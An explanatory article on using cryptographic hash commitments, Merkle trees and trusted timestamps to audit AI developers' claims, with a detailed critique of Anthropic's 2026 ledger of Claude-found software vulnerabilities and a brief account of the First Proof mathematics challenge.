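# Hash Commitments for Auditing AI Developers

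## How a hash commitment works and what it proves

A hash commitment is a cryptographic technique for fixing the contents of a document without showing it to anyone. The document's holder computes a short string of characters from it, called a hash, and publishes the hash or gives it to another party. Once the document is released, perhaps years later, anyone with the hash can check that the document matches it.

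This technique is useful to AI developers because they often cannot publish evidence about their systems when they gather it. The record of a safety test may contain trade secrets, customers' data, or instructions that would help somebody make a weapon. A developer can promise to show the record to an auditor in a year, but the auditor will not be able to tell from the file alone whether it has been altered, because anyone who edits the text can edit the dates too. An auditor who has held a hash of the record from the start can check in seconds whether it has changed.

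### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software vulnerabilities uses a function from the newer SHA-3 family. The same file always gives the same digest. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, used a file containing only "Hello World!" and a line break as his example when he announced the free timestamping service OpenTimestamps. The file's SHA-256 digest begins 03ba204e. Changing one character of the file gives a new digest with no visible relation to the old one.

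There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and no limit on the number of files, so some files must share a digest. The function's security depends on how hard they are to find. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given digest. For SHA-256, the general method is to try inputs until one fits, which takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. Collisions are easier to find than preimages because the searcher can choose both files.

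### Commit, store, open, check

The simplest commitment of this kind is

C = H(r || m)

where m is the document, H is the hash function and r is a nonce, a long random value that the developer draws afresh for each commitment. The two bars mean that the developer joins r and m end to end before hashing. Suppose the document reports a test from March, in which a model answered 34.5% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly. The procedure then has four steps.

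1. The developer saves the report in its final form, draws a nonce of 256 random bits, computes C, and publishes C or sends it to the auditor.
2. The developer stores the report and the nonce unchanged, and keeps both secret.
3. To open the commitment, the developer gives the auditor the report and the nonce.
4. The auditor joins them, runs the same hash function and compares the result with C.

In the first step, the developer has to put C somewhere outside its control. A hash stored in the same database as the file protects very little, since anyone who can alter the file can compute a new hash to match. Abak (2026) acknowledges that at the lowest assurance level of *AIREP*, a proposed format for records of what AI systems decide, an attacker can fabricate a whole new chain of records whose hashes all agree with one another.

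The opening can stay private. A developer may publish C and show the report to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The public then relies on the auditor's word that the report matched C.

A commitment scheme must be hiding, so that the commitment reveals nothing about the information behind it, and binding, so that nobody can open it to a different value (Balan, Learney and Wood, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). The paper gives the example of a company that commits to facts about its model, such as the set of training data, and later opens the commitment to a regulator. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an insurance company that could quietly switch to a different pricing model after passing an audit. A commitment made during the audit ties the company to the model that passed, but customers also need a cryptographic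 proof that each answer they receive came from that model.

### Binding and collisions

Binding protects the auditor against the developer, so it requires a collision-resistant hash function. The developer writes the document and chooses the nonce. Before committing, a dishonest developer could therefore prepare two reports, one with a good result and one with a bad result, and vary their spacing, wording and nonces, looking for versions that share a hash. Preimage resistance does not protect against this, because the developer is searching for a collision.

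The number of hashes the search requires can be estimated by counting pairs. N hashes form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once N reaches roughly 2¹²⁸, far short of 2²⁵⁶. For the same reason, a group of just 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. Still, 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine computing a billion billion hashes per second would need about ten trillion years to compute that many.

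The proof that binding rests on collision resistance is short. If a developer can open C to two different documents, then two different inputs both hash to C, and that pair is a collision. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves a version of this for audit records made up of several separately hashed fields. With k fields, the chance of passing off one record as evidence of two different events is at most k times the chance of finding a collision, and k is typically 12 or less. (Kao's company, Codebat Technologies, has patent applications on parts of the design.)

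A hash commitment fails if the hash function is weak, as three researchers showed with a joke prediction of the 2008 American presidential election. On 30 November 2007, almost a year before the vote, they published a commitment to the winner's name. Their page, *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007), credited the prediction to the computing power of a Sony PlayStation 3. It truthfully promised that the document behind the hash named only one candidate. But the hash function was MD5, an older design with a 128-bit digest and known flaws, and the researchers had prepared 12 different predictions with the same MD5 hash, so they could reveal the correct one after the election. According to *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president*, an account from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, the PlayStation could construct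 matching hashes for two quite different files in less than two days.

An auditor should therefore first check which hash function the developer used. The date of the commitment also matters. The three researchers had to build their collision before they published the hash, because they couldn't change the hash afterwards. If someone learned to find SHA-256 collisions in 2030, a commitment that could be shown to date from 2026 would still bind its maker. To cheat, the developer would have to find a second file that matched a digest the auditor already had, which is about as hard as finding a preimage.

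### Guessing the contents

Hiding protects the developer against everybody else. Preimage resistance seems to provide it only for inputs that nobody can guess. Suppose the developer hashes a bare test score, without a nonce. A score between 0.0% and 100.0%, to one decimal place, has 1,001 possible values. A rival or a journalist can hash "0.0", "0.1" and so on until a result matches the published hash, which takes at most 1,001 trials. Graphics cards can manage billions of trials a second. This attack doesn't invert the hash function, so a better hash function wouldn't stop it.

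A longer document gives less protection than its length suggests. If the report follows a standard template and only the score is unknown, an attacker who has seen the template can still find the score in at most 1,001 trials. A report may contain enough unpredictable detail to be safe, but to rely on that, the developer would have to judge what every possible reader already knows.

The nonce makes that judgement unnecessary. With 256 random bits in front of the score, an attacker who guesses "34.5" cannot test the guess without also guessing the nonce, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible nonces for every possible score. The developer must draw the nonce from a proper source of randomness and use it only once. If two commitments share a nonce, opening one exposes the other to the guessing attack. The developer must also keep the nonce for as long as the document, because without it even an honest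 developer cannot open the commitment.

A digest has the same length whatever the size of the file, so it also conceals that size. Kao notes that entry size can leak information in ordinary logs, where an unusually large entry may reveal that a hospital's system handled a medical image. The number of commitments and their published dates remain visible, and a burst of commitments before a product launch may tell outsiders something.

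### Agreeing on the bytes

A hash function processes bytes regardless of their meaning, so a stray line break causes a mismatch just as a rewritten conclusion does. If the recomputed hash differs from C, the auditor learns that the bytes differ but not how.

For a finished PDF or an archive of log files the remedy is to keep the exact file and never save it again. The difficulty comes with records that live in a database and leave it in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Two programs might export the same test result like this:

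```
{"score": 34.50, "model": "A"}
{"model":"A","score":34.5}
```

These lines contain the same record, but their hashes are completely different. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman), a specification for "canonical" JSON, sets rules that leave only one way to write each record. A program must remove the spaces between elements, sort the field names, write every number in one standard form and encode the text as UTF-8. These rules turn both lines above into the second one. The order of items in a list stays the same because it may matter. The specification also shows how a sample record is converted, down to its bytes, so that programmers can test their software against it.

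Some of the rules prevent cheating. RFC 8785 forbids a record from using the same field name twice. Many programs that read a record with two "score" fields silently keep only the first or the last, so the same record could show 4.5 on one screen and 34.5 on another. Abak has the check for duplicates run on the raw text, before any program can discard one of them.

Converting a record to canonical form can lose numeric precision. In Rundgren and colleagues' sample, for example, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Records that differ only in such a digit have the same canonical text and therefore the same hash. The specification recommends storing numbers that need more digits as text, which the rules leave unchanged.

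The parties also need a rule for joining the nonce to the document. If they write both as plain characters and don't fix the nonce's length, the nonce 12 followed by the score 34.5 gives "1234.5", and so does the nonce 123 followed by the score 4.5. The input to the hash function is identical in both cases, so the developer could open one commitment as either score without finding a collision. Kao's proof excludes this by requiring that different events always be encoded as different bytes in at least one field. A nonce of exactly 32 bytes meets the requirement here.

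### Many files under one hash

If a developer publishes a single hash of all its test transcripts, an auditor needs every transcript to check it. That is awkward when there are thousands of transcripts and the auditor wants to see only a handful, especially if the rest contain customers' data. The developer could instead publish a separate hash for each transcript. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, also lets the auditor check individual transcripts without seeing the rest, but the developer publishes only one hash for the whole collection.

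To commit to eight transcripts, for example, the developer hashes each one together with its own nonce, which gives eight leaves, L1 to L8. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the root. It sends only the root to the auditor.

```
                  root
             /            \
         N1-4              N5-8
        /    \            /    \
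     N1-2    N3-4      N5-6    N7-8
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4    L5  L6  L7  L8
```

To open the sixth transcript, the developer hands over that transcript, its nonce and an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: L5, N7-8 and N1-4. The auditor computes L6 from the transcript and nonce, combines it with L5 to get N5-6, combines that with N7-8 to get N5-8, and combines N1-4 with the result to get the root. If this root matches the one the developer committed to, the sixth transcript was in the tree. The three hashes reveal nothing about the other seven transcripts, provided that each has its own nonce. Without nonces, the auditor could use L5 to run the guessing attack on the fifth transcript.

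An inclusion proof grows slowly with the number of transcripts because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. A million transcripts need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. The proof is therefore 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used Merkle trees to timestamp all 750 million of the Archive's files. In a single tree of that size, each proof would be 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

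*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Its trees put a zero byte in front of every leaf and a byte with the value one in front of every pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these prefixes, someone could present the 64 bytes that go into N5-6 as a file, and the hashes would still lead to the same root. The root of a tree of eight transcripts would then also match a tree with fewer entries, including some that aren't transcripts.

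Merkle trees also let an auditor check a random sample of transcripts. Once the root is fixed, the auditor picks leaf numbers at random and asks for the matching transcripts. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider trained a model as agreed, also picks its samples after the commitment, so the provider cannot know in advance which parts of the training will be inspected. If the developer has no genuine transcript for 1% of the leaves, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer should publish the number of leaves with the root, because an auditor cannot tell it from the root alone.

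### Dating a commitment

An auditor who received C in March knows that it existed in March. But often nobody has appointed an auditor yet, or the developer wants to be able to convince people in general. A date on the developer's own website is then weak evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same objection to a company's own audit logs. Such logs may reveal tampering, but the operator is still one of the parties everyone has to trust. A trusted timestamp provides evidence from outside the developer that the hash existed by a certain time.

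One long-standing method uses a timestamping authority, a company or public body that acts like a notary. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the protocol. The developer sends the authority a hash. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together with a key it uses only for this purpose, and returns the signed token. It never receives the document, and it may examine the hash only to check that it has the right length for the hash function. It should reject requests that use a hash function it knows to be weak. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

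Trust in the timestamp then depends on the authority and its key. A thief with the key could sign tokens bearing any past date, and Adams and colleagues advise that once a key has leaked, no token signed with it can be trusted. The authority's record of the tokens it issued may help distinguish genuine tokens from backdated ones. Getting tokens from two separate authorities is another safeguard, since a forger would then need both keys. Keys also have a limited lifetime, so a developer that expects an audit in ten years should have its old tokens timestamped again before then.

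OpenTimestamps replaces the notary with Bitcoin, whose public ledger consists of blocks that each carry an approximate time. Because writing every hash into the ledger separately would be slow and expensive, a server gathers hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and places only the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Each user's timestamp is the path of hashes from their file up to the block. According to the OpenTimestamps web page, *A timestamping proof standard*, the user's browser computes the hash, so the file stays private. Todd argues that the server cannot forge a date because the proof relies on Bitcoin, and that the worst the server can do is go offline. The resulting date is imprecise, though Todd estimates that a block's time is very probably accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. This imprecision hardly matters for a safety report that an auditor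 will read a year later.

The service returns a provisional timestamp within about a second, but this timestamp depends on the service's servers to supply the rest of the path later. The developer should fetch the complete proof once the Bitcoin transaction has gone through, normally within hours, and keep it with the file. After that, verification needs only the proof and a copy of Bitcoin's block headers.

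Both methods show that a file existed by a certain date. They don't show how much older the file is, who made it (Adams and colleagues forbid the authority to name the requester in the token), or what else the same person timestamped that day. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat a year earlier, and points out that this person could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat. A developer could do the same with conflicting results. A public log of hashes has a related weakness because a dishonest operator could show different copies to different readers.

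### What a matching hash leaves open

If the hashes match, the auditor knows that these are the bytes the developer committed to. If the commitment has a timestamp, the auditor also knows that the bytes existed by that date. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* calls this an "existence and integrity proof". An audit usually has to establish more than this, and a hash commitment leaves four gaps.

The committed content may be false. If the model scored 34.5% and the developer wrote down 4.5% before committing, the false report will pass every later check against the commitment. Abak explains, under the heading "Evidence is not truth", that a producer with a valid signing key can issue a well-formed, correctly signed report of something that never happened. To find out whether the score is right, the auditor has to repeat the test or get evidence from a source other than the developer.

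The evidence may also be incomplete. A developer that ran the test five times can commit to the most flattering run and not disclose the other four. Random sampling does not help, because it draws only from records in the tree. Linking the records in a chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before, does not help either, since Abak notes that a valid partial chain does not prove that the chain is complete. The auditor needs to compare the records with an outside count, such as the number of test runs in the computing bills.

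The timestamp on a hash shows the latest date the file could have been created, but not how much earlier it was created. If the hash of a log describing a March test first appears in October, the log could have been written in October. Todd gives the example of a break-in at a data centre. The intruder cannot have forged records timestamped before the break-in, but could have forged and timestamped any later ones. A developer that commits on the day of the test leaves far less room for doubt than one that waits until a regulator contacts it.

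A hash commitment cannot force the developer to open it. The developer may lose the nonce, delete the file or refuse, and until the commitment is opened, an auditor cannot tell C from the hash of a blank page. *OVIG* therefore assumes separately that the commitments are binding and that the provider keeps the evidence available. A contract or law has to require the second, with a deadline for opening the commitment. An auditor with enough leverage can also insist that the developer leave a copy of the file and the nonce with a third party on the day it commits.

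## Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software vulnerabilities

If someone finds a security flaw, or vulnerability, in widely used software and publishes the evidence immediately, attackers can use the flaw before the software's maintainers have fixed it. Finders therefore usually tell the maintainers privately and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Until they publish, everyone else has to take their word for what they found. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was holding thousands of unpublished findings, and it published hashes so that outsiders could check its claims later.

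### The hashes of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at attacking software that the company did not plan to release it generally. Instead, it gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a technical post published the same day, reported that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Over 99% of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so the post could describe only a few.

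Carlini and colleagues published hashes for some of the other vulnerabilities. The body of the post contains 15, each a SHA-3-224 digest of 56 hexadecimal digits. The hashed documents are reports of flaws in, or working attacks on, products such as web browsers, operating systems and cryptography libraries. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party.

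They concede in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". An outsider can rule out empty files because Anthropic hashed the documents without a nonce. The SHA-3-224 digest of an empty file begins 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes does. But a file of random characters would have produced an equally convincing hash, so the hashes still don't show that the files contain anything meaningful.

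The post's explanation of why the hashes bind Anthropic is less sound. It relies on preimage resistance, which makes it hard for anyone to learn a document's contents from its hash, and adds that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because binding depends on collision resistance. The 2008 election hoaxers got around binding with MD5 even though nobody had a practical way to find MD5 preimages. The post's reasoning would cover only a company that wrote its reports honestly and started looking for substitutes afterwards.

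The error has no practical effect here. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding SHA-3-224 collisions, so a search would take around 2¹¹² attempts. A machine computing a billion billion hashes per second would need about 165 million years.

### From a blog post to a ledger

On 22 May Anthropic replaced this handful of hashes with a ledger of hashes on a new public dashboard. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published that day, linked to the dashboard and reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. According to the update, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The next day Coopersmith (2026) sent a message titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* from an Oracle address to a public security mailing list. It gave the dashboard's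 opening figures as 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed across 281 open-source projects.

The ledger has entries for findings that Anthropic has reported to software maintainers or plans to report. Claude models produce candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce each flaw and writes a report if it is real. Anthropic sends others to the maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings.

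Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to compute an entry's hash. It is the SHA-3-512 digest of a JSON record in canonical form. The record contains:

- the finding's identifier, title, project and bug class
- the "target commit", meaning the exact version of the source code that Claude examined, and the location of the flaw in it
- the times of discovery and of the record's creation
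- the severity according to Claude and according to the security firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- the SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept, a file that demonstrates the flaw

Anthropic writes "null" for any field that it does not know or does not commit. The last field is itself a commitment to the demonstration file, so Anthropic can reveal the report without revealing the file, and cannot later substitute a different file without detection.

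Outsiders see more of an entry as disclosure proceeds:

1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date.
2. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the entry's status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. Nobody outside can check the ratings against the hash yet.
3. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the identifier, project and bug class, and publishes a "finding card" with the full JSON record for download.

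Hashes make corrections awkward, since any edit to a record produces a new digest. Anthropic's rule is never to remove a hash. If it edits a record, it marks the old entry as withdrawn and adds a new one. It also withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known. It uses a separate "duplicate" label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. If a security firm changes a severity rating, the card shows the new rating next to the committed one. Mistaken advisory numbers stay visible but struck through, and a wrong patch date stays on the finding's timeline, worded as a correction.

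The programme has grown quickly. The May column below comes from the launch version of Anthropic's dashboard, and the November column comes from the version published on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
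| Sent to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |

Anthropic calls the vulnerabilities in the last row "disclosed", meaning disclosed to the maintainers, not to the public. In November they were spread across 680 projects, and to Anthropic's knowledge maintainers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%. The ledger had 7,349 entries. If each disclosed vulnerability has one active entry, the other 2,262 entries are either for vulnerabilities that Anthropic has not yet reported or are withdrawn or duplicates.

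### Checking an opened entry

One of the opened entries concerns a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Carlini and colleagues could discuss the flaw in April because it was already public. The dashboard lists it as ANT-2026-MVVACQKN and also gives its number in CVE, an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, which is CVE-2026-4747. An auditor could check the entry as follows.

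1. Copy the entry's hash, which has 128 hexadecimal digits. The best source is a copy of the ledger that somebody outside Anthropic saved before the company opened the entry.
2. Download the JSON record from the finding card, and don't save it again from a text editor, which might add a line break.
3. Compute the record's SHA-3-512 digest. With the free program OpenSSL, the command is:

```
openssl dgst -sha3-512 record.json
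```

4. Compare the result with the hash from step 1.
5. Read the record and compare it with the card. The two may legitimately differ in places, for example if Anthropic has renamed the bug class since. The published field list doesn't include patch dates, advisory numbers or the maintainer's own severity rating, so the hash does not protect those.

If an auditor takes both the hash and the record from Anthropic's site at the same time, a match shows very little, because Anthropic could have written both just beforehand. If the record matches a copy of the hash that someone outside Anthropic saved earlier, the match shows that the record existed by the date of that copy.

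The target commit can provide evidence of the earliest date a record could have been written. FreeBSD's developers keep a public history of their source code, with a date for every version, and a record that names a particular version cannot be older than that version. An early copy of the hash gives the auditor a latest date as well, and neither date depends on Anthropic's word.

Even if it matches, the hash for this flaw adds almost nothing, because Anthropic described the flaw publicly on 7 April, more than six weeks before the ledger existed. A hash can show that Anthropic knew of a flaw before the public did only if the hash was published before the flaw was.

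### The "Date committed" column

Each entry has a "Date committed". Anthropic warns that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it, so the hash may not have bound Anthropic from that date.

Anthropic made stronger claims about the ledger in earlier descriptions. At launch, it wrote that a finding's existence and commitment date "can be proved without revealing its content". An earlier version of its *Disclosure ledger* page described each hash as "published immediately as proof of possession" once a security firm had validated the finding.

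Anthropic did not publish the hashes immediately. Patrick Garrity follows the ledger for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that nothing had changed on it in the nearly three weeks since launch. His later review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates almost five months into Project Glasswing.

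Suppose an entry is dated 1 June but first appeared in the 26 August update. An outsider can confirm only the August date. Anthropic could have computed the hash on any of the 86 days in between.

This gap matters when several people find the same flaw. In his later review, Garrity counted 18 opened findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June he mentioned a flaw in OpenSSL that AISLE, a security company, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. A hash published before the patch came out is strong evidence that Anthropic found the flaw independently, but one published afterwards is no evidence of this, since by then anyone could have written the report by studying the patch. Garrity suggests that maintainers or other researchers found the flaws first, and does not accuse Anthropic of copying from patches.

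A trusted timestamp would close the gap and take very little effort to add. Anthropic could put each day's hashes into a Merkle tree and have the root timestamped, or send every hash to a log that somebody else keeps. Neither the dashboard nor its explanatory page mentions any such arrangement. The delay seems to have shortened for some entries, since the newest one in the 2 November snapshot is dated 1 November.

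Outsiders could also date the dashboard's data themselves. Each snapshot ends with a checksum, a SHA-3-512 hash of the structured data behind the page. The checksum doesn't establish a date while it appears only on Anthropic's site, but if a reader posted its 128 digits to a public mailing list on the same day, there would be independent evidence that all the data it covers existed by then. Coopersmith's message of 23 May did something similar for the launch totals.

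### Entries without a nonce

The published list of fields does not include a nonce, so how well an entry hides its contents depends on how hard the record is to guess. An attacker who wants to know which program has an unpatched critical flaw can learn the format from the opened records and, once Anthropic has sent its report, the severity ratings and discovery date from the ledger.

The identifier gives little protection. After a fixed prefix it has eight characters, each a letter or digit, so there are at most 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. At a billion trials per second, an attacker could try them all in 47 minutes. The exact times in the record multiply the number of combinations to try, but attackers can narrow those times down.

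The longer fields are much harder to guess. To test a guess, the attacker has to match the description, technical details and reproduction steps character for character. They also need the SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept, which they can't compute without that exact file. Guessing is therefore impractical against a complete record, since anyone who could supply all this would already have the report.

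A record with "null" in most of its long fields would be easier to guess. Every digest has the same length, so outsiders cannot tell which closed entries have such records. Anthropic can tell, and it could treat those entries differently.

The lack of a nonce creates a second, smaller risk. An attacker who buys a stolen record can hash it and look for the result in the ledger. A match confirms that the record is genuine and the flaw is worth exploiting. Adding a field with a random 32-byte nonce to each new record would rule out guessing, and auditors could keep hashing the whole file. But a buyer could still check a stolen record against the ledger, because the stolen copy would include the nonce. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to store each nonce apart from its record until it opened the entry.

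### Withdrawn entries and findings outside the ledger

If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, outsiders only ever see its hash and date, struck through. This weakens the ledger as a record of how often Claude is right. Even without hash collisions, a company could mislead people by committing to a thousand doubtful findings, opening only the ones that turn out well, and withdrawing the rest.

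The rule against removing hashes is a partial safeguard because it keeps the number of withdrawals visible. In his later review, Garrity counted 2,736 entries, of which 245 were withdrawn, 2 were duplicates, and only 202 were fixed. He wrote that this made him question Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of the findings its firms had reviewed were real.

The two figures are compatible, though. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the flaw is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. It also withdraws an entry whenever it edits the record. Some of the 245 withdrawn entries may therefore be false alarms, while others may be reports in which Anthropic corrected a typo. The public cannot tell which are which because the entries stay closed. Anthropic could help by showing which new entry replaces an edited one, and by opening withdrawn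 entries once there is no flaw left to keep secret.

Even a perfect ledger would cover only part of what Claude produces. The ledger has 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, and it has no hashes for candidates that Anthropic doesn't plan to report. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie raised this problem ten days after the April announcement. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, they called the published examples "a highlight reel" and asked how often the model flags correct code as vulnerable. The firms' 94.2% is only a partial answer, because it covers just the 6,376 findings that they reviewed, about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says that it prioritises critical and high-severity ones. Reviewing a random sample of all the candidates would give a better estimate.

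### Opening on time

A hash does not oblige Anthropic to open an entry by any particular date, but the company's disclosure policy sets deadlines. In June Garrity quoted two passages from the policy that he found contradictory. In one, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. In the other, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The passages are consistent if Anthropic first announces that a flaw exists and explains it fully later, which would also account for the "90 plus 45 days" in the April post. The policy also allowed 14-day extensions and let Anthropic move deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

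In June, Garrity found ten entries that had passed the 90-day mark without being opened, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. The ledger was not updated until late August, so the ten stayed closed there for over two more months. Some may have qualified for an exception, but outsiders could not tell from the ledger. Garrity also warns against using the ledger's "public reveal" dates to judge whether entries opened on time, because they do not match the days the entries actually opened.

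*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or earlier if a patch comes out. It will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch. The 90-day deadline still covers flaws reported before 2027.

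The 15 hashes from April are harder to follow up because the 135 days run from the private report to the affected party, and the post doesn't give the dates of those reports. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the 135 days ended by 20 August 2026. These flaws probably include a cryptography library flaw that became public on the morning of the post.

In May the post still had hashes where the links were due to go. Opening a ledger entry for the same flaw would not open the April hash, because the two are digests of different files. To open the April hash, Anthropic has to publish the original document, byte for byte. Its November dashboard doesn't list the April hashes or show which of them Anthropic has opened. In his two reviews, Garrity compares only counts, dates and severity ratings, and he doesn't mention checking any April hashes or recomputing any from the ledger.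 Whether Anthropic kept the April promise therefore remains unconfirmed.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

A hash cannot show that a flaw is real. That evidence has to come from other people, who vary in how independent they are of Anthropic.

Anthropic chooses and hires the security firms. As of April, their reviewers had checked only 198 reports, agreeing exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from these reviews to "thousands" of severe flaws. The objection was fair at the time, but the firms have since confirmed more than 6,000 findings as real.

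Maintainers are more independent, and know their own software best. By November they had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, although a response doesn't mean they agreed. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Of Mythos's five findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings in one well-tested project are weak evidence of the overall rate of false alarms, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without a firm's review, and warns on its dashboard that these may contain false positives.

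Maintainers also rate the flaws as much less serious than Claude does. Among flaws in the ledger rated by both, Garrity found that Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had called only 51.3% high or critical. The security firms, by contrast, gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude on 88.0% of 1,868 findings in the November figures. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it assesses a flaw. Claude's original rating is part of the hashed record, so if the hash was public before the maintainer replied, Anthropic cannot later lower the rating undetected to make Claude look better calibrated.

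A patch is better evidence than a reply, because it shows the maintainers accepted that something needed fixing, and anyone can read the change in open-source code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than its true positive rate, though a slow one. Advisories are a less complete record of fixes, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing one. The November dashboard shows 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. These can't be added to get the number of separate flaws, because one finding can have both.

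The published totals have not always agreed. In his later review, Garrity compared the dashboard's 421 patched findings with the 202 that the ledger showed as fixed. He also found 82 CVE numbers in the main ledger but only 70 in the separate CVE list, and suspected that AI had helped compile the data with too little human review. Schneier also questioned the data in the May update, writing in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about it and objecting to the company's refusal to release details.

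Some of the mismatch may result from the staged reveal, since Anthropic withholds identifiers until the disclosure window closes and the issuing authority has published the record. Anthropic has also publicly corrected three of its totals, which were lower in November than in October. It explained that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings and that it had stopped counting some withdrawn ones.

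In April, Schneier and Lie called for independent auditing. An auditor with confidential access could open the withdrawn entries, check a random sample of those still closed, and compare Anthropic's internal dates with the emails that maintainers received. The auditor would need only the hashes already in the ledger to check whether Anthropic had changed any of those records since publishing their hashes.

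## Results and test plans committed before the outcome is known

The entries in Anthropic's ledger describe flaws that Claude had already found, but a developer can also commit to something before anybody knows the outcome. If it commits to its answer to a problem before the solution becomes public, it cannot have copied the solution. Committing to the pass mark for a safety test before running the test likewise means that it cannot change the mark to suit the score. Both claims depend on the order of two events, so an auditor needs good evidence of when each happened.

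### First Proof

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten research problems that had come up in their own work. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online. They wanted to know whether AI systems could solve such problems without an expert's help. Daniel Spielman, one of the eleven mathematicians, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that almost all papers on the subject came from the companies that make the models, and read a little like advertising.

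The group released the problems on 5 February 2026, posted the answers on its website in encrypted form, and made them readable at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 13 February. Anyone with the key can recover a document from an encrypted file, whereas a hash can only be used to check a document that someone already has. But encryption alone doesn't always commit the organisers to one set of answers. With a one-time pad, a simple cipher that offers perfect secrecy, a cheat can make a key that decrypts the same file to any text of the same length. Organisers who also want to prove that they haven't changed their answers can publish a hash of them next to the encrypted file.

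The encryption kept the group's answers from AI systems that could search the web, but it couldn't remove answers that were already online. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a web archive held a sketch of the proof for the first problem, and a proof nearly identical to the group's proof for the ninth already existed.

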